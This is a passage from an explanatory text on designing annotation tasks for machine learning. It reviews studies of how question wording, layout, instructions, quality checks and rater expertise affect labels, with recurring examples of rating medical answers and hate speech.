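Balagopalan and colleagues scored every model against direct verdicts, which gave models trained on direct verdicts an advantage. The size of the loss measures how much the two kinds of label differ, but it can't establish which kind is right. Somebody who thinks the workers were too lenient could take the same results as a reason to prefer the feature labels.

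The researchers reply that such a system is meant to automate the judgements people actually reach, so those judgements are "arguably" the correct labels. They leave open whether people ought to settle the facts first and then apply the rule, but point out that respected institutions often do not. Juries usually give a verdict without first reporting their findings of fact, and US Supreme Court justices vote on the outcome before one of them writes the reasons.

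This reply is convincing for dress codes, where breaking the rule means little more than doing what reasonable people would call breaking it. It is much less convincing for a school's peanut ban, because whether a meal contains peanuts is a matter of fact and a lenient judgment could put a child in hospital. The study avoided such features, choosing sugar content over allergens so that workers would not need specialist knowledge.

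A wrong dose is wrong whether or not a rater wants to penalise the answer. A builder who wants to measure medical accuracy should therefore ask whether the answer is accurate, and ask people who can tell. Asking whether the answer breaks a rule makes more sense for deciding which answers the site should take down, because that decision involves weighing harms.

The gap may be a different size in practice, for two reasons. The researchers picked items in which at least one banned feature was arguably present, so an ordinary collection, with more clear-cut items, would probably show a smaller gap. The rules were also fictional, and the verdicts had no real consequences. If they had, raters might have been more lenient or taken more care.

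### Whose standard the rater applies

The builder must also decide whether raters should use their own standard or one the builder supplies. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these the descriptive and prescriptive approaches. They had three groups of 20 Mechanical Turk workers label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. All were hard cases on which an earlier panel of three raters had split two to one.

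| Question | Further instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Disregard what other people would think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines; disregard personal feelings | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

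The kappa here is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters. In the first group, chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement.

The third group is the most relevant to a builder writing a short prompt. Its members were given a definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members. They agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their personal opinions did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. Röttger and colleagues infer that workers with little guidance fall back on their own views. Adding "accurate means free of false claims" to a medical prompt may likewise change very little.

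The second group's high kappa shows that its members applied the guidelines in much the same way, but it does not measure how well the guidelines describe hate speech. A researcher who studies how opinions differ needs the first question, and a company that enforces a content policy needs the second, so Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general. They object to datasets whose creators never chose between the two, because the labels then neither record a range of opinions nor reflect one policy consistently.

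Both this study and that of Balagopalan and colleagues use the word "descriptive", but they mean different things by it. For Röttger and colleagues, it means that raters use their own standard. For Balagopalan and colleagues, it means that raters report features without judging a violation. A builder has to make both choices, which gives four possible prompts:

| | Rater's own standard | Builder's standard |
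|---|---|---|
| **Report a feature** | "Do you find this answer misleading?" | "By the definition below, is this answer misleading?" |
| **Judge a violation** | "Should the site remove this answer?" | "Does this answer break the rule below?" |

Röttger and colleagues compared the columns, and Balagopalan and colleagues compared the rows. Balagopalan and colleagues classify both of Röttger's questions as descriptive, in their own sense of the word, because neither directly asks whether a post breaks a platform's policy. The distinction is not very sharp, though, because saying that a post "meets the criteria for hate speech" is close to accusing its author of wrongdoing, and some workers may have treated it as an accusation.

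### Whether a label fits and which label is best

A yes-or-no question can also mislead because the rater never sees the alternatives. The best-known case is ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photos in 1,000 classes that became a standard test for image recognition. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) trace many of its faults to the question its creators asked workers.

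ImageNet's creators searched the web for the name of each class, then showed Mechanical Turk workers a grid of the results and had them select every photo that contained an object of that class. If enough workers selected a photo, the search term became its label. The workers read a description of that class but never learned what the other classes were. Someone checking photos for one breed of terrier didn't know that ImageNet had 24 terrier breeds, and so had no reason to look for the details that distinguish the breeds.

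Tsipras and colleagues repeated the original question for 10,000 of the photos, with about 14 possible labels for each. For nearly 40% of the photos, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the ImageNet label. Even for photos with a single object, they often accepted several labels, sometimes as many as ten. The researchers then showed the most popular labels for each photo side by side to new workers, who had to choose one label per object. These workers settled on far fewer labels even though they were no more expert than the first group, so much of the confusion came from the form of the question.

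The original question was also a poor way to find the main subject of a photo. In 2,156 of the 10,000 photos, workers found objects from more than one class. In 650 of those, most workers chose something other than the ImageNet label as the main object. For example, photos in the class "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a military uniform more prominently than the helmet.

Models trained on ImageNet still predicted the official label for such photos much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. Tsipras and colleagues conclude that the models had probably learned patterns in the dataset, for example that uniforms often appear in photos labelled "pickelhaube", while pickelhauben appear less often in photos labelled as uniforms. A model can gain accuracy on ImageNet this way without getting better at recognising what a photo mainly shows. Beyer, Hénaff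 and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, used a more careful procedure to collect new labels for ImageNet's validation photos. Recent models improved substantially less on the new labels than on the original ones.

The question "Is this an acceptable answer to the patient's question?" has the same weakness as the ImageNet question. A rater who sees only GPT-3's reply about lung surgery has little reason to doubt it. A rater who also sees the physician's reply can notice that the two conflict, but still needs medical knowledge to judge which is right, just as a rater given a list of terrier breeds still needs to know how the breeds differ. Showing options side by side helps most when raters have the relevant knowledge but a question about a single option gives them no reason to use it.

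### Vague words and precise tests

Small changes of wording often have unpredictable effects. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, had Mechanical Turk workers mark the important words in film reviews and common-sense quiz questions. They used 100 texts of each kind, with three workers per text, and varied how they described importance to the workers. Researchers use such marks to test software that is supposed to identify the words behind a model's decision.

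| Which words to mark | Share of words marked, reviews | Share of words marked, quiz questions |
|---|---|---|
| Words that "support" the answer | 36% | 32% |
| Words "critical for predicting" the answer | 29% | 43% |
| Words whose removal would lower your confidence in the answer | 21% | 20% |

Replacing "support" with "critical for predicting" made workers mark fewer words in the reviews and more in the quiz questions. Chiang and Lee found no meaningful pattern in the effects of the vague wordings. The removal test gave the shortest selections for both kinds of text and, for reviews, the best agreement between workers. Workers agreed more in general on the quiz questions, and most of the patterns of agreement in the reviews did not appear there, so a precise wording will not always raise agreement by much.

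A precise test can also change what raters judge. If a review calls a film "superb" and "wonderful", removing either word barely lowers a reader's confidence that the review is positive. A worker who applies the removal test strictly could leave both words unmarked, although each clearly supports the answer. The same trade-off arises when raters judge medical answers. They would probably agree well on "Does this answer tell the patient to see a doctor?", because anyone can check it, but an answer can include that advice and still be wrong about the treatment.

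The wording also changed which software method agreed better with workers in Chiang and Lee's comparisons. When workers marked the "parts" of a review that "support" its sentiment, a method called Integrated Gradients agreed with them better than a simpler method did (a kappa of 0.42 against 0.39). When they marked the "parts" that are "critical for predicting" the sentiment, Integrated Gradients agreed with them less well than the simpler method did (0.35 against 0.42). Some of that reversal may be noise because there were so few texts, but a researcher who had tried only one wording would not have known that the ranking was in doubt.

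Language models used in place of human raters are also sensitive to wording. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had a model act as an investor and choose between two descriptions of a business, asking each question 20 times. Asking which was "more likely to succeed" and which was "a better idea" produced nearly identical answers, while asking which was "better written" shifted the answers by 12 to 13 percentage points. The answers evidently did not reflect only a general preference for one text. But, at least for this pair of texts, asking about the idea instead of success would not have helped to separate good ideas from likely successes.

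The assigned role had a much larger effect. When Camuffo and colleagues kept "more likely to succeed" and changed only the role, the model's answers as an "environmental activist" differed from its answers as an "investor" by 69 points and from its answers as a "founder" by 85. Which business will succeed does not depend on who is making the forecast, so a gap that large suggests that, in at least one of the roles, the model instead answered the easier question of which business such a person would favour.

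## Instructions, question order and checks on effort

After the wording of a question is settled, the labels can still depend on how many questions share a screen, which one comes first, how long the instructions are and how the builder checks whether raters read them. One reason is that raters paid by the task save effort where they can.

Survey researchers call this satisficing, which means giving an answer that is good enough to move on instead of working out the best one. Common shortcuts are picking the first option that seems reasonable, agreeing with whatever the question asserts, and giving every item nearly the same score. Unlike satisficing, which is a way of making less effort, attribute substitution can affect a rater who is trying hard.

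Satisficing can produce random error, when a rater clicks at random, or shared error, when raters always click "yes, this answer is accurate" and so make the same mistakes on the bad answers.

### The same two questions in five layouts

For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) hired 917 American workers through the platform Prolific to judge 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. All read the same definitions and examples, and each judged up to 50 tweets. The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of five layouts and collected three ratings per tweet in each layout.

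| Layout | Rated hate speech | Rated offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| A: both questions on one screen, tick all that apply | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| D: all the tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| E: all the tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

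Layout A, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks, produced the lowest rates of both hate speech and offensive language. Some workers may have ticked the first box that fitted and moved on. The hate speech box came first, so this would explain why the rate of offensive language was 7.2 points lower than in layout B, while the rate of hate speech was only 2.8 points lower. But seeing the two options together may also have led workers to distinguish them more sharply and stop counting hateful tweets as offensive too. The study can't separate these explanations, and the researchers wrote that they should have included a sixth layout with the boxes reversed.

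In layouts D and E, whichever question came second got fewer yes answers. The share of yes answers fell from 59.0% to 54.4% for offensive language and from 33.5% to 31.8% for hate speech. Boredom or fatigue could explain this, since workers were reviewing the same 50 tweets again, but Kern and colleagues did not test for it.

These differences are large compared with ordinary sampling error. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same 44,900 ratings and found that the variance of the estimated rates was 13 to 15 times as large when it included variation between layouts as when it included only the sampling of 3,000 tweets. A margin of error based only on the number of tweets would therefore need to be nearly four times as wide. Some of the extra variation presumably comes from having different workers in each group.

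Kern and colleagues also trained BERT, a standard text-classification model, separately on the ratings from each layout. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on "yes" items and the accuracy on "no" items. On test ratings pooled from all five layouts, the offensive language models ranged from 77.2% (layout A) to 80.2% (layout C), and the hate speech models from 68.1% (C) to 70.4% (B).

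The layouts probably differed more in how noisy the ratings were, and in how readily workers said yes, than in what workers took hate speech to be. If the models had learned a different idea of hate speech from each layout, each model should have done best on test ratings from its own layout, but none of the results showed this. For offensive language, models trained on layout A did worst on every test set, including layout A's own. The models' predictions also agreed more closely than the labels did. For hate speech, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48 to 0.60 between the majority labels of any two layouts, and 0.75 to 0.84 between the predictions of the corresponding models.

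The layout used to collect the test labels still affected the scores. Models scored lower on detecting offensive language and higher on detecting hate speech when the researchers tested them on ratings from layout A. A builder who collects all the test labels in one layout will not see this effect.

Testing a layout on a language model first is cheap, but the model may not respond to it as people do. Reiter and colleagues had seven language models label the same tweets in 12 task designs. Asking both questions together raised the rate at which the models labelled tweets offensive by 2.7 points, whereas it had lowered the rate for human raters by 6.0 points.

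The order of the items also affects ratings. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found in three crowdsourced datasets that ratings depended partly on the previous item. A poor item could push the next score up or down. If every rater sees the medical answers in the same order, the answer about emphysema always follows the same one, and the raters share the resulting error. Shuffling the order for each rater varies the preceding answer, so the error tends to average out. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, recommend shuffling for all labelling tasks, along with a pilot and definitions that stay on the screen. Kern and colleagues suggest also varying the layout between raters. The labels would then not all depend on one layout, although nobody knows which of the five layouts produced labels closest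 to the truth.

### Questions with checkable answers

One way to discourage satisficing is to make it take as much work as answering honestly. *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk* (Kittur, Chi and Suh, 2008) is a well-known early test of this approach. Workers rated the quality of 14 Wikipedia articles on a seven-point scale for five cents a time, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experienced Wikipedia administrators.

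In the first experiment, workers rated how well written, accurate, neutral and well structured each article was, as well as its overall quality, and then suggested improvements. Nearly half of the suggestions were empty, unhelpful or pasted from one article to the next. In the second experiment, before rating each article, workers had to count its references, images and sections and supply four to six keywords that summarised it.

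| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 58 | 124 |
| Ratings | 210 | 277 |
| Invalid comments | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Finished in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Median time | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Correlation with administrators' ratings | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The usual reading is that the checkable questions brought the crowd closer to the experts. The evidence for that is weak, because a correlation over 14 articles is very imprecise. The standard test converts each correlation r to atanh(r), which makes its error roughly normal, and divides the difference by its standard error:

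z = (atanh 0.66 − atanh 0.50) / √(1/11 + 1/11) = (0.793 − 0.549) / 0.426 = 0.57

Each 11 is the number of articles minus three. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time. The test treats the two correlations as independent, although both come from the same articles and administrators. With a test that allows for this, the difference would be significant only if the two crowds' average ratings correlated at about 0.94 or more, which is hard to believe given how many junk comments the first crowd left. The 95% confidence intervals for the correlations are −0.04 to 0.81 for the first version and 0.20 to 0.88 for the second.

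Besides adding checkable questions, the redesign replaced several ratings with a single one for overall quality and collected slightly more ratings per article. It also changed the request for comments, so the two rates of invalid comments measure different things. A worker who replied "well written" when asked for improvements counted as invalid in the first experiment, but may have thought that the article needed none. The longer times are weak evidence that workers read more carefully, since counting references takes time.

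The results may also have depended on which workers happened to take part. Eight workers gave 73% of the suspect responses in the first experiment, so the second could have improved a good deal because workers like them stayed away. Kittur and colleagues would say that the new questions put them off, which is plausible. The drop in junk comments is too large to be explained by definition alone. The redesign probably did increase effort, but it is much less certain that it made the ratings more valid.

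Checkable questions can also change what raters judge. Counting references draws raters' attention to them, and Kittur and colleagues suggest that this helped because administrators consider references too. In the medical task, it could make ratings worse. A rater who has just counted an answer's sources may give it credit for having them, and Anthropic's workers already tended to prefer replies with web links that did not work.

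### What attention checks catch

Many projects use separate checks on effort. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a project in which workers rated tweets for offensiveness in batches of 40 questions. Five of the 40 were checks: an item that told the worker which answer to give, two repeated items, and two tweets with obvious answers. The researchers discarded any batch with two or more mistakes on the checks, which removed 12% of the data. With only two answer options, a worker clicking at random would pass such a test 19% of the time.

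The medical task could include similar checks: an item with an instruction to click "no", two repeated answers, and two answers that are obviously right or wrong, such as advice to drink bleach. A careful rater with no medical training would pass all five checks and then accept GPT-3's answer about lung surgery. A rater who judges answers by their polish would also pass the repeated items, because the answer is equally polished both times. These checks remove some random error, but they don't test whether the remaining raters know enough to judge the answers.

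Attention checks are also imperfect measures of effort. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) points out that workers can easily tell them from real items, so they can pass the checks and do the rest badly. In *Attentive Turkers* (2016), Hauser and Schwarz predicted that Mechanical Turk workers would do better on such checks than university participants because the workers are "a population that learns", and found that they did. Practice at passing checks may not improve work on the task. *Can we trust online crowdworkers?* (2020) cites work by Berinsky and colleagues in which training workers raised their pass rates considerably without producing better data.

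The pass mark is also partly arbitrary. In *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021), the researchers acknowledge that their checks may have been too sensitive. If they had rejected only people who failed more than one check, they would have classed 26 of their 564 participants (4.6%) as inattentive.

An entrance exam made of real items is a stricter test, since it measures whether people can do the task. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) describes an exam for workers who had to pick out what an image showed from a list. Of the 7,765 workers who began the training, 6,477 got at least three of its five items right and moved on to the exam. Only 1,138 of them, about 15% of those who started, got at least 18 of the 21 exam items right. All the items had unambiguous answers, so even this exam did not test hard cases. A medical version might leave the builder with very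 few raters. Builders can also hide items with known answers among the real ones and use the results to correct labels afterwards.

Written reasons are more informative than most checks because they can show what a rater is judging. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) asked for a reason with 28% of the choices in its preference data. It removed more than 350 people from the project for repeatedly failing quality checks, for example by pasting in the same reasons or apparently using AI to write them. In the medical task, an attention check would miss a rater who makes an effort but judges the wrong thing, such as one who explains a "yes" with "clear and friendly".

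### Longer instructions and pictures

Checks can show that raters read the instructions, but that helps only if the instructions resolve questions about how to label. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, tested three versions of the instructions for outlining surgical instruments in frames from videos of keyhole surgery.

| Version | Length | Content |
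|---|---|---|
| Minimal text | 7 slides, 168 words | Common cases |
| Extended text | 10 slides, 446 words | Adds counterexamples and uncommon cases |
| Extended text with pictures | 16 slides, 961 words | Adds illustrations, including of rare cases |

The annotators were 156 employees of four labelling companies and 708 Mechanical Turk workers, each of whom saw only one version. For each version, each company and the Mechanical Turk group outlined the instruments in 234 frames, four times per frame. The researchers counted severe errors, such as missing an instrument, and measured how well the outlines overlapped with reference outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1.

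Adding pictures reduced severe errors in all five groups, by 14% on Mechanical Turk and by a median of 34% at the companies. The gains came mainly on difficult frames, such as those with poor lighting or overlapping instruments. The longer text made no significant difference, although professional annotators had told the researchers in a survey that detailed text and pictures both improve their work.

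The pictures may not explain all of the improvement, because the illustrated version also had more than twice as many words as the extended text. The extra words are an unlikely explanation, though, since the first increase in length brought no improvement. The researchers also ran the three versions one after another, always in the same order, and used only one set of images.

Longer text did help in the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, where detailed guidelines raised agreement but a one-sentence definition did not. The two results are compatible if instructions help by settling cases that raters would otherwise get wrong. Hate speech has many borderline cases that a written rule can decide. Most people can recognise a surgical instrument from a short description, and when the instrument is half hidden in shadow, a picture is more useful than further text.

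The companies did far better than Mechanical Turk with every version. With minimal text, their median overlap score was 0.93, against 0.67 for Mechanical Turk. Poor effort probably explains part of the gap. *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with the same three versions, classed about 20% of the Mechanical Turk images as spam, meaning deliberately poor work submitted for the money, and found none from the companies. Yet every Mechanical Turk worker had an approval rate of at least 98% over thousands of tasks. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2023) likewise mentions observations that filtering for 95% approval no longer works.

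*Quality Assured* also tested the companies' own quality control, in which an experienced employee reviewed every image and corrected its annotation where necessary. With either of the longer versions of the instructions, this review left the median overlap unchanged at two companies and improved it by less than 2% at the other two. Better instructions had a larger effect, so a builder with a fixed budget should probably spend it on instructions first.

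### Finding the ambiguous cases first

People who write instructions already know what they mean, so it is hard for them to know which cases the instructions should settle. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a comparison of experts, students, crowd workers and language models, reports that annotators misread its guidelines in systematic ways. The researchers concluded that good interface design alone could not prevent this. Annotators share errors of this kind, and checks on effort will not find them.

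Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, have crowd workers look for the problem cases before labelling begins. Their procedure, Find-Resolve-Label, has three steps:

1. **Find.** Workers read the draft question, such as "Is there a dog in this image?", and see one ambiguous example. They search the web for a different one and give it a short tag, such as "toy dog".
2. **Resolve.** The requester goes through the examples and marks the useful ones as "yes" or "no".
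3. **Label.** Other workers label the real items, with the marked examples added to the instructions. If a trial batch still has too many errors, the requester repeats the first two steps.

The workers found cases that the researchers had not thought of. One submitted a photo of a Chihuahua tagged "toy dog", which the researchers learned is a term for small breeds. Another sent a photo of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter. When workers could see earlier submissions, 14 of 15 examples fitted the task, compared with 9 of 15 when they worked alone.

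Pradhan and colleagues tested the labelling step with three questions. They gave each question two possible meanings, some deliberately odd. Nine workers labelled the images under each condition. The table gives their accuracy.

| Question and intended meaning | No examples | Random examples | Ambiguous images | Tags only | Images and tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: real dogs | 76% | 83% | 88% | 91% | 91% |
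| Dog: real dogs, wolves and foxes | 70% | 66% | 90% | 91% | 87% |
| Fake dog: animals that resemble dogs | 48% | 59% | 69% | 79% | 82% |
| Fake dog: cartoons, toys, statues and so on | 79% | 86% | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| Toy dog: small breeds | 69% | 79% | 89% | 91% | 88% |
| Toy dog: children's toys | 93% | 96% | 94% | 97% | 97% |

Ambiguous examples helped most when the requester's meaning was unusual. For the second and third rows, workers who saw random examples were right on only about 42% of the ambiguous images, and the majority vote of nine workers was wrong. One labelled example could also help workers label related cases. In the second row, workers who saw a robot dog labelled "no" also labelled stuffed toys correctly, without having been shown one.

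Wolves and foxes remained difficult. In the second row, where they counted as dogs, accuracy on them was 37% with no examples and 74% with tags, but only 48% with images and tags. These figures appear to rest on three images, so the differences between them are uncertain. More likely than not knowing the species, workers recognised the wolves and kept to the ordinary meaning of "dog". Pradhan and colleagues suggest that workers couldn't tell the species apart, but a worker who mistook a wolf for a dog would have correctly answered "yes".

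The gains would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers acted as the requester and filled their set of 40 images with ambiguous cases, some of which came from the Find step.

For the medical labels, raters could usefully flag answers that are true but leave out a warning, or that suit adults but not children. The builder can decide whether such answers should count as accurate. Judging whether a particular answer leaves out an important warning takes medical knowledge, so a physician would have to mark many of the examples.

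Rädsch and colleagues point out that a task may need medical knowledge for writing the instructions but not for the labelling. This is true of surgical instruments, because the same few rules apply to every frame and fit on 16 slides. The builder could also add the physician's explanation of subcutaneous emphysema to the instructions, so that raters could grade GPT-3's answer correctly. But most of the other answers depend on different facts, and an expert writing a note for each one might as well grade the answers directly.

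## What raters without expertise can and cannot judge

The builder still has to decide which judgements to leave to people with no medical training.

Domain expertise is the knowledge or skill a rater needs beyond what the labelling prompt provides, so it depends on the prompt as well as the person. For example, a rater needs less medical knowledge to judge GPT-3's answer about lung surgery if the prompt includes the physician's explanation.

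Raters can't make up for a lack of medical knowledge by trying harder or learning the guidelines. A contractor may know a project's rules by heart and still know nothing about lungs. Medical knowledge doesn't replace familiarity with the guidelines either, since a physician new to the project may misread the rating scale.

Belonging to an affected group is sometimes a form of expertise. Someone who has had emphysema may know which answers would frighten or confuse a patient, but that experience is little help in judging whether an operation works.

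Asking workers whether they are experts does not reliably identify experts. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), participants decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Workers on Prolific who had declared expertise in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who had not. Local student assistants, who spoke English as a second language, scored 80.8%. The researchers suspect that the platform's description of "English language" expertise did not make clear that it meant linguistics.

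### Three conditions for a valid rating

Non-experts are likely to give valid ratings when three conditions hold:

1. **The evidence is visible.** Everything the rater needs is in the item or is something that nearly every adult knows.
2. **The prompt can convey the criterion.** A definition and a few examples are enough to show the rater what counts.
3. **The rater can check the answer in the time allowed.**

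Questions about the same medical answer can differ on all three:

| Question | Visible evidence? | Criterion fits in the prompt? | Checkable in a minute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer tell the patient to see a doctor? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it contradict the attached guideline? | Yes, if the guideline is in plain language | Yes | Only if the guideline is short |
| Is it true that little research exists on this drug combination? | No | Yes | No |
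| Is this the right treatment for this patient? | No | No | No |

The third question comes from a real case, in which a patient with a pacemaker asked the website that Shekar and colleagues used as their source about combining medical marijuana with two blood pressure drugs. GPT-3's answer was that research on this was limited. Raters without medical training can understand that claim, but checking it requires searching the medical literature.

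Raters can't be relied on to notice when they know too little to judge an answer. In another of Shekar and colleagues' experiments, 98 participants guessed whether medical answers came from a doctor or a language model. They were right about half the time, no better than chance. When the answer came from a doctor, their average confidence was 3.94 out of 5 whether they guessed right or wrong. This suggests that many raters who should click an "I can't tell" button wouldn't, although guessing an answer's source is a different task from judging its accuracy.

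### Where crowds match experts

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) provide the best-known evidence in favour of crowds in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* They collected ten Mechanical Turk ratings per item on five language tasks and compared them with existing expert labels. All 21,690 ratings cost $25.82.

| Task | Items | Result with ten workers | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score six emotions in a headline | 100 | Correlation of 0.67 with experts | 0.58 for a single expert |
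| Score how similar two words are | 30 | Correlation of 0.952 with earlier ratings | 0.958 in an earlier study |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 800 | 89.7% accuracy | Experts agree on 91% to 96% |
| Say which of two events came first | 462 | 94% accuracy | None for the same task |
| Pick the meaning of "president" | 177 | 99.4% accuracy | 98% for the best software |

On the emotion task, one worker's ratings correlated less well with the other experts' average than one expert's did (0.42 against 0.58), but the average of four workers' ratings was as good as one expert's. The number of workers needed varied by emotion. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise nine. For fear, even the average of ten workers did not match one expert (0.689 against 0.711).

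The result for fear looks like a limit on what non-experts can judge, but it may mostly be random error. By the Spearman–Brown logic, averaging k ratings raises their correlation with an outside standard from r₁ to:

rₖ = r₁ × √(Rₖ / R₁)

For fear, one worker's correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.418 and ten workers' was 0.689, which implies that a single rating had a reliability of about 0.30 and that about 15 workers would match one expert. The same calculation reproduces the published figures of seven workers for joy and nine for surprise, so it is probably a fair guide. However many workers were added, the correlation for fear would level off at about 0.77. The experts' agreement with each other implies that it should reach about 0.93 if both groups meant the same thing by fear.

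The crowd also caught a mistake by the experts, who had labeled "president" as the head of a company in a sentence that began "The Egyptian president said he would visit Libya today". Nine of the ten workers disagreed. After the researchers corrected the label, the crowd's accuracy on the task was 100%. The expert label was presumably a slip, and ten independent readers can expose that kind of error.

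All five tasks meet the three conditions. The evidence is in a sentence or two, the criterion is easy to explain, and an answer takes seconds. Snow and colleagues chose tasks that they thought would be "sufficiently natural and learnable for non-experts", and they simplified one by cutting the possible relations between two events from fourteen to two. The results therefore show how well crowds can do on suitable tasks, but not how many tasks are suitable. Snow and colleagues also developed a way to correct for individual workers' biases, which improved the labels on two of the tasks.

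Crowd workers have also done well on a harder judgement. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), German-speaking Prolific workers labelled TikTok comments for hate speech, and an expert relabelled 120 of them without seeing the workers' answers. The expert agreed with the workers' majority label on 88.3% of these comments (kappa 0.73), and on 96.3% of those where the workers were unanimous.

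The expert also agreed with individual workers more (an average kappa of 0.65) than the workers agreed with each other (0.47). This is expected when workers and experts judge the same thing and the workers' errors are random, because the expert's label is then close to the centre of the workers' labels. In SummEval, by contrast, workers agreed with each other but not with the experts. A builder can make this comparison with a small expert sample. The TikTok result comes from one expert and six workers who had passed a qualification round, so an open crowd might do worse.

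### Empathy, judged by experts and crowds

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three communication experts rated the support on 21 qualities drawn from four rating schemes. The study compared the experts' ratings with those of crowd workers and language models, using a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

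The median kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.33 between experts and the crowd, and 0.60 between experts and the language models. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its full table supports 0.33.) The crowd also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 qualities, which is a shared error if the experts are right.

The overall figures hide large differences between questions:

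| What raters judged | Kappa between experts | Kappa between experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the reply expresses warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Whether the reply is relevant | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Whether it explores the person's experiences | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| How much practical advice it gives | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Whether it would make the person feel validated | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Whether it dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 |

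Warmth and relevance fit the three conditions, and the crowd did well on both. The conditions do not easily explain the result for practical advice. Anyone can see whether a message contains advice, yet the crowd agreed with the experts on this far less than the experts agreed with each other.

Raters could see the advice but may not have known how much counted as a lot, because the prompt gave little guidance. The same thing happened with a reply that asked, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The experts all called this weak exploration because it was superficial and left the work to the person in trouble, while the crowd worker called it strong. The experts apparently shared a standard that wasn't in the question.

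Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the workers may also have made less effort. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this of crowd workers more generally. Its crowd workers agreed less with the researchers' human coders than the coders did with each other, on both easier and harder tasks. If missing expertise were the only problem, the gap should have narrowed on the easier tasks.

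But some of the workers' mistakes seem to come from a different understanding of empathy. One supporter wrote that "we all wish things were different". The experts saw this as dismissive, because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One worker agreed, while others said that it validated the person's emotions, showed understanding or encouraged them to say more. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one worker saw validation or understanding, whereas the experts never disagreed with one another in this way.

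Kumar and colleagues conclude that neither training nor averaging closes the gap between crowd workers and experts. Their evidence on training is mixed. Workers on one of the four datasets had an hour of training, and on two of its three questions they agreed with the experts at least as well as the experts agreed with each other. They fell short on the third, exploration. The evidence on averaging comes from a dataset with about three workers per conversation. It shows that a few extra ratings don't solve the problem, but it doesn't rule out a gain from ten.

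### Translation, judged by professionals and crowds

Translation is a useful test because both texts are on the screen, where anyone who reads both languages well can compare them. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers and professional translators score the same translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Some translations were by humans and the rest by machines, and the raters were not told which were which. The professionals gave three ratings per segment, usually a sentence, and the crowd gave one.

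The averages below come from the scores they published for each system.

| | Human translations | Machine translations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, crowd | 5.18 | 5.00 | 0.18 |
| English to German, professionals | 4.79 | 3.68 | 1.11 |
| Chinese to English, crowd | 5.06 | 5.01 | 0.05 |
| Chinese to English, professionals | 4.32 | 3.98 | 0.34 |

Crowd workers scored machine translations more than a point higher on average than professionals did, and hardly distinguished them from human translations. For Chinese to English, they scored eight of the ten translation sources within 0.12 points of each other. They gave their highest score to a machine system that the professionals ranked seventh, and they put the professionals' second choice, a human translation, in seventh place. The correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.3.

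For English to German the rankings were much closer, with a correlation of 0.94. The crowd's scores were inflated and bunched together, but averaging them over 1,418 segments still put the systems in nearly the right order. A builder could have used those ratings to choose the best system, but could not have relied on them in the same way to label each translation, because a single label does not benefit from that averaging.

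Linguists paraphrased an existing English-to-German translation as heavily as they could, changing its words and sentence structure. Professionals ranked the result third, above every machine translation, while the crowd ranked it fifth, below two machine translations. Freitag and colleagues take this as support for the view that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the original.

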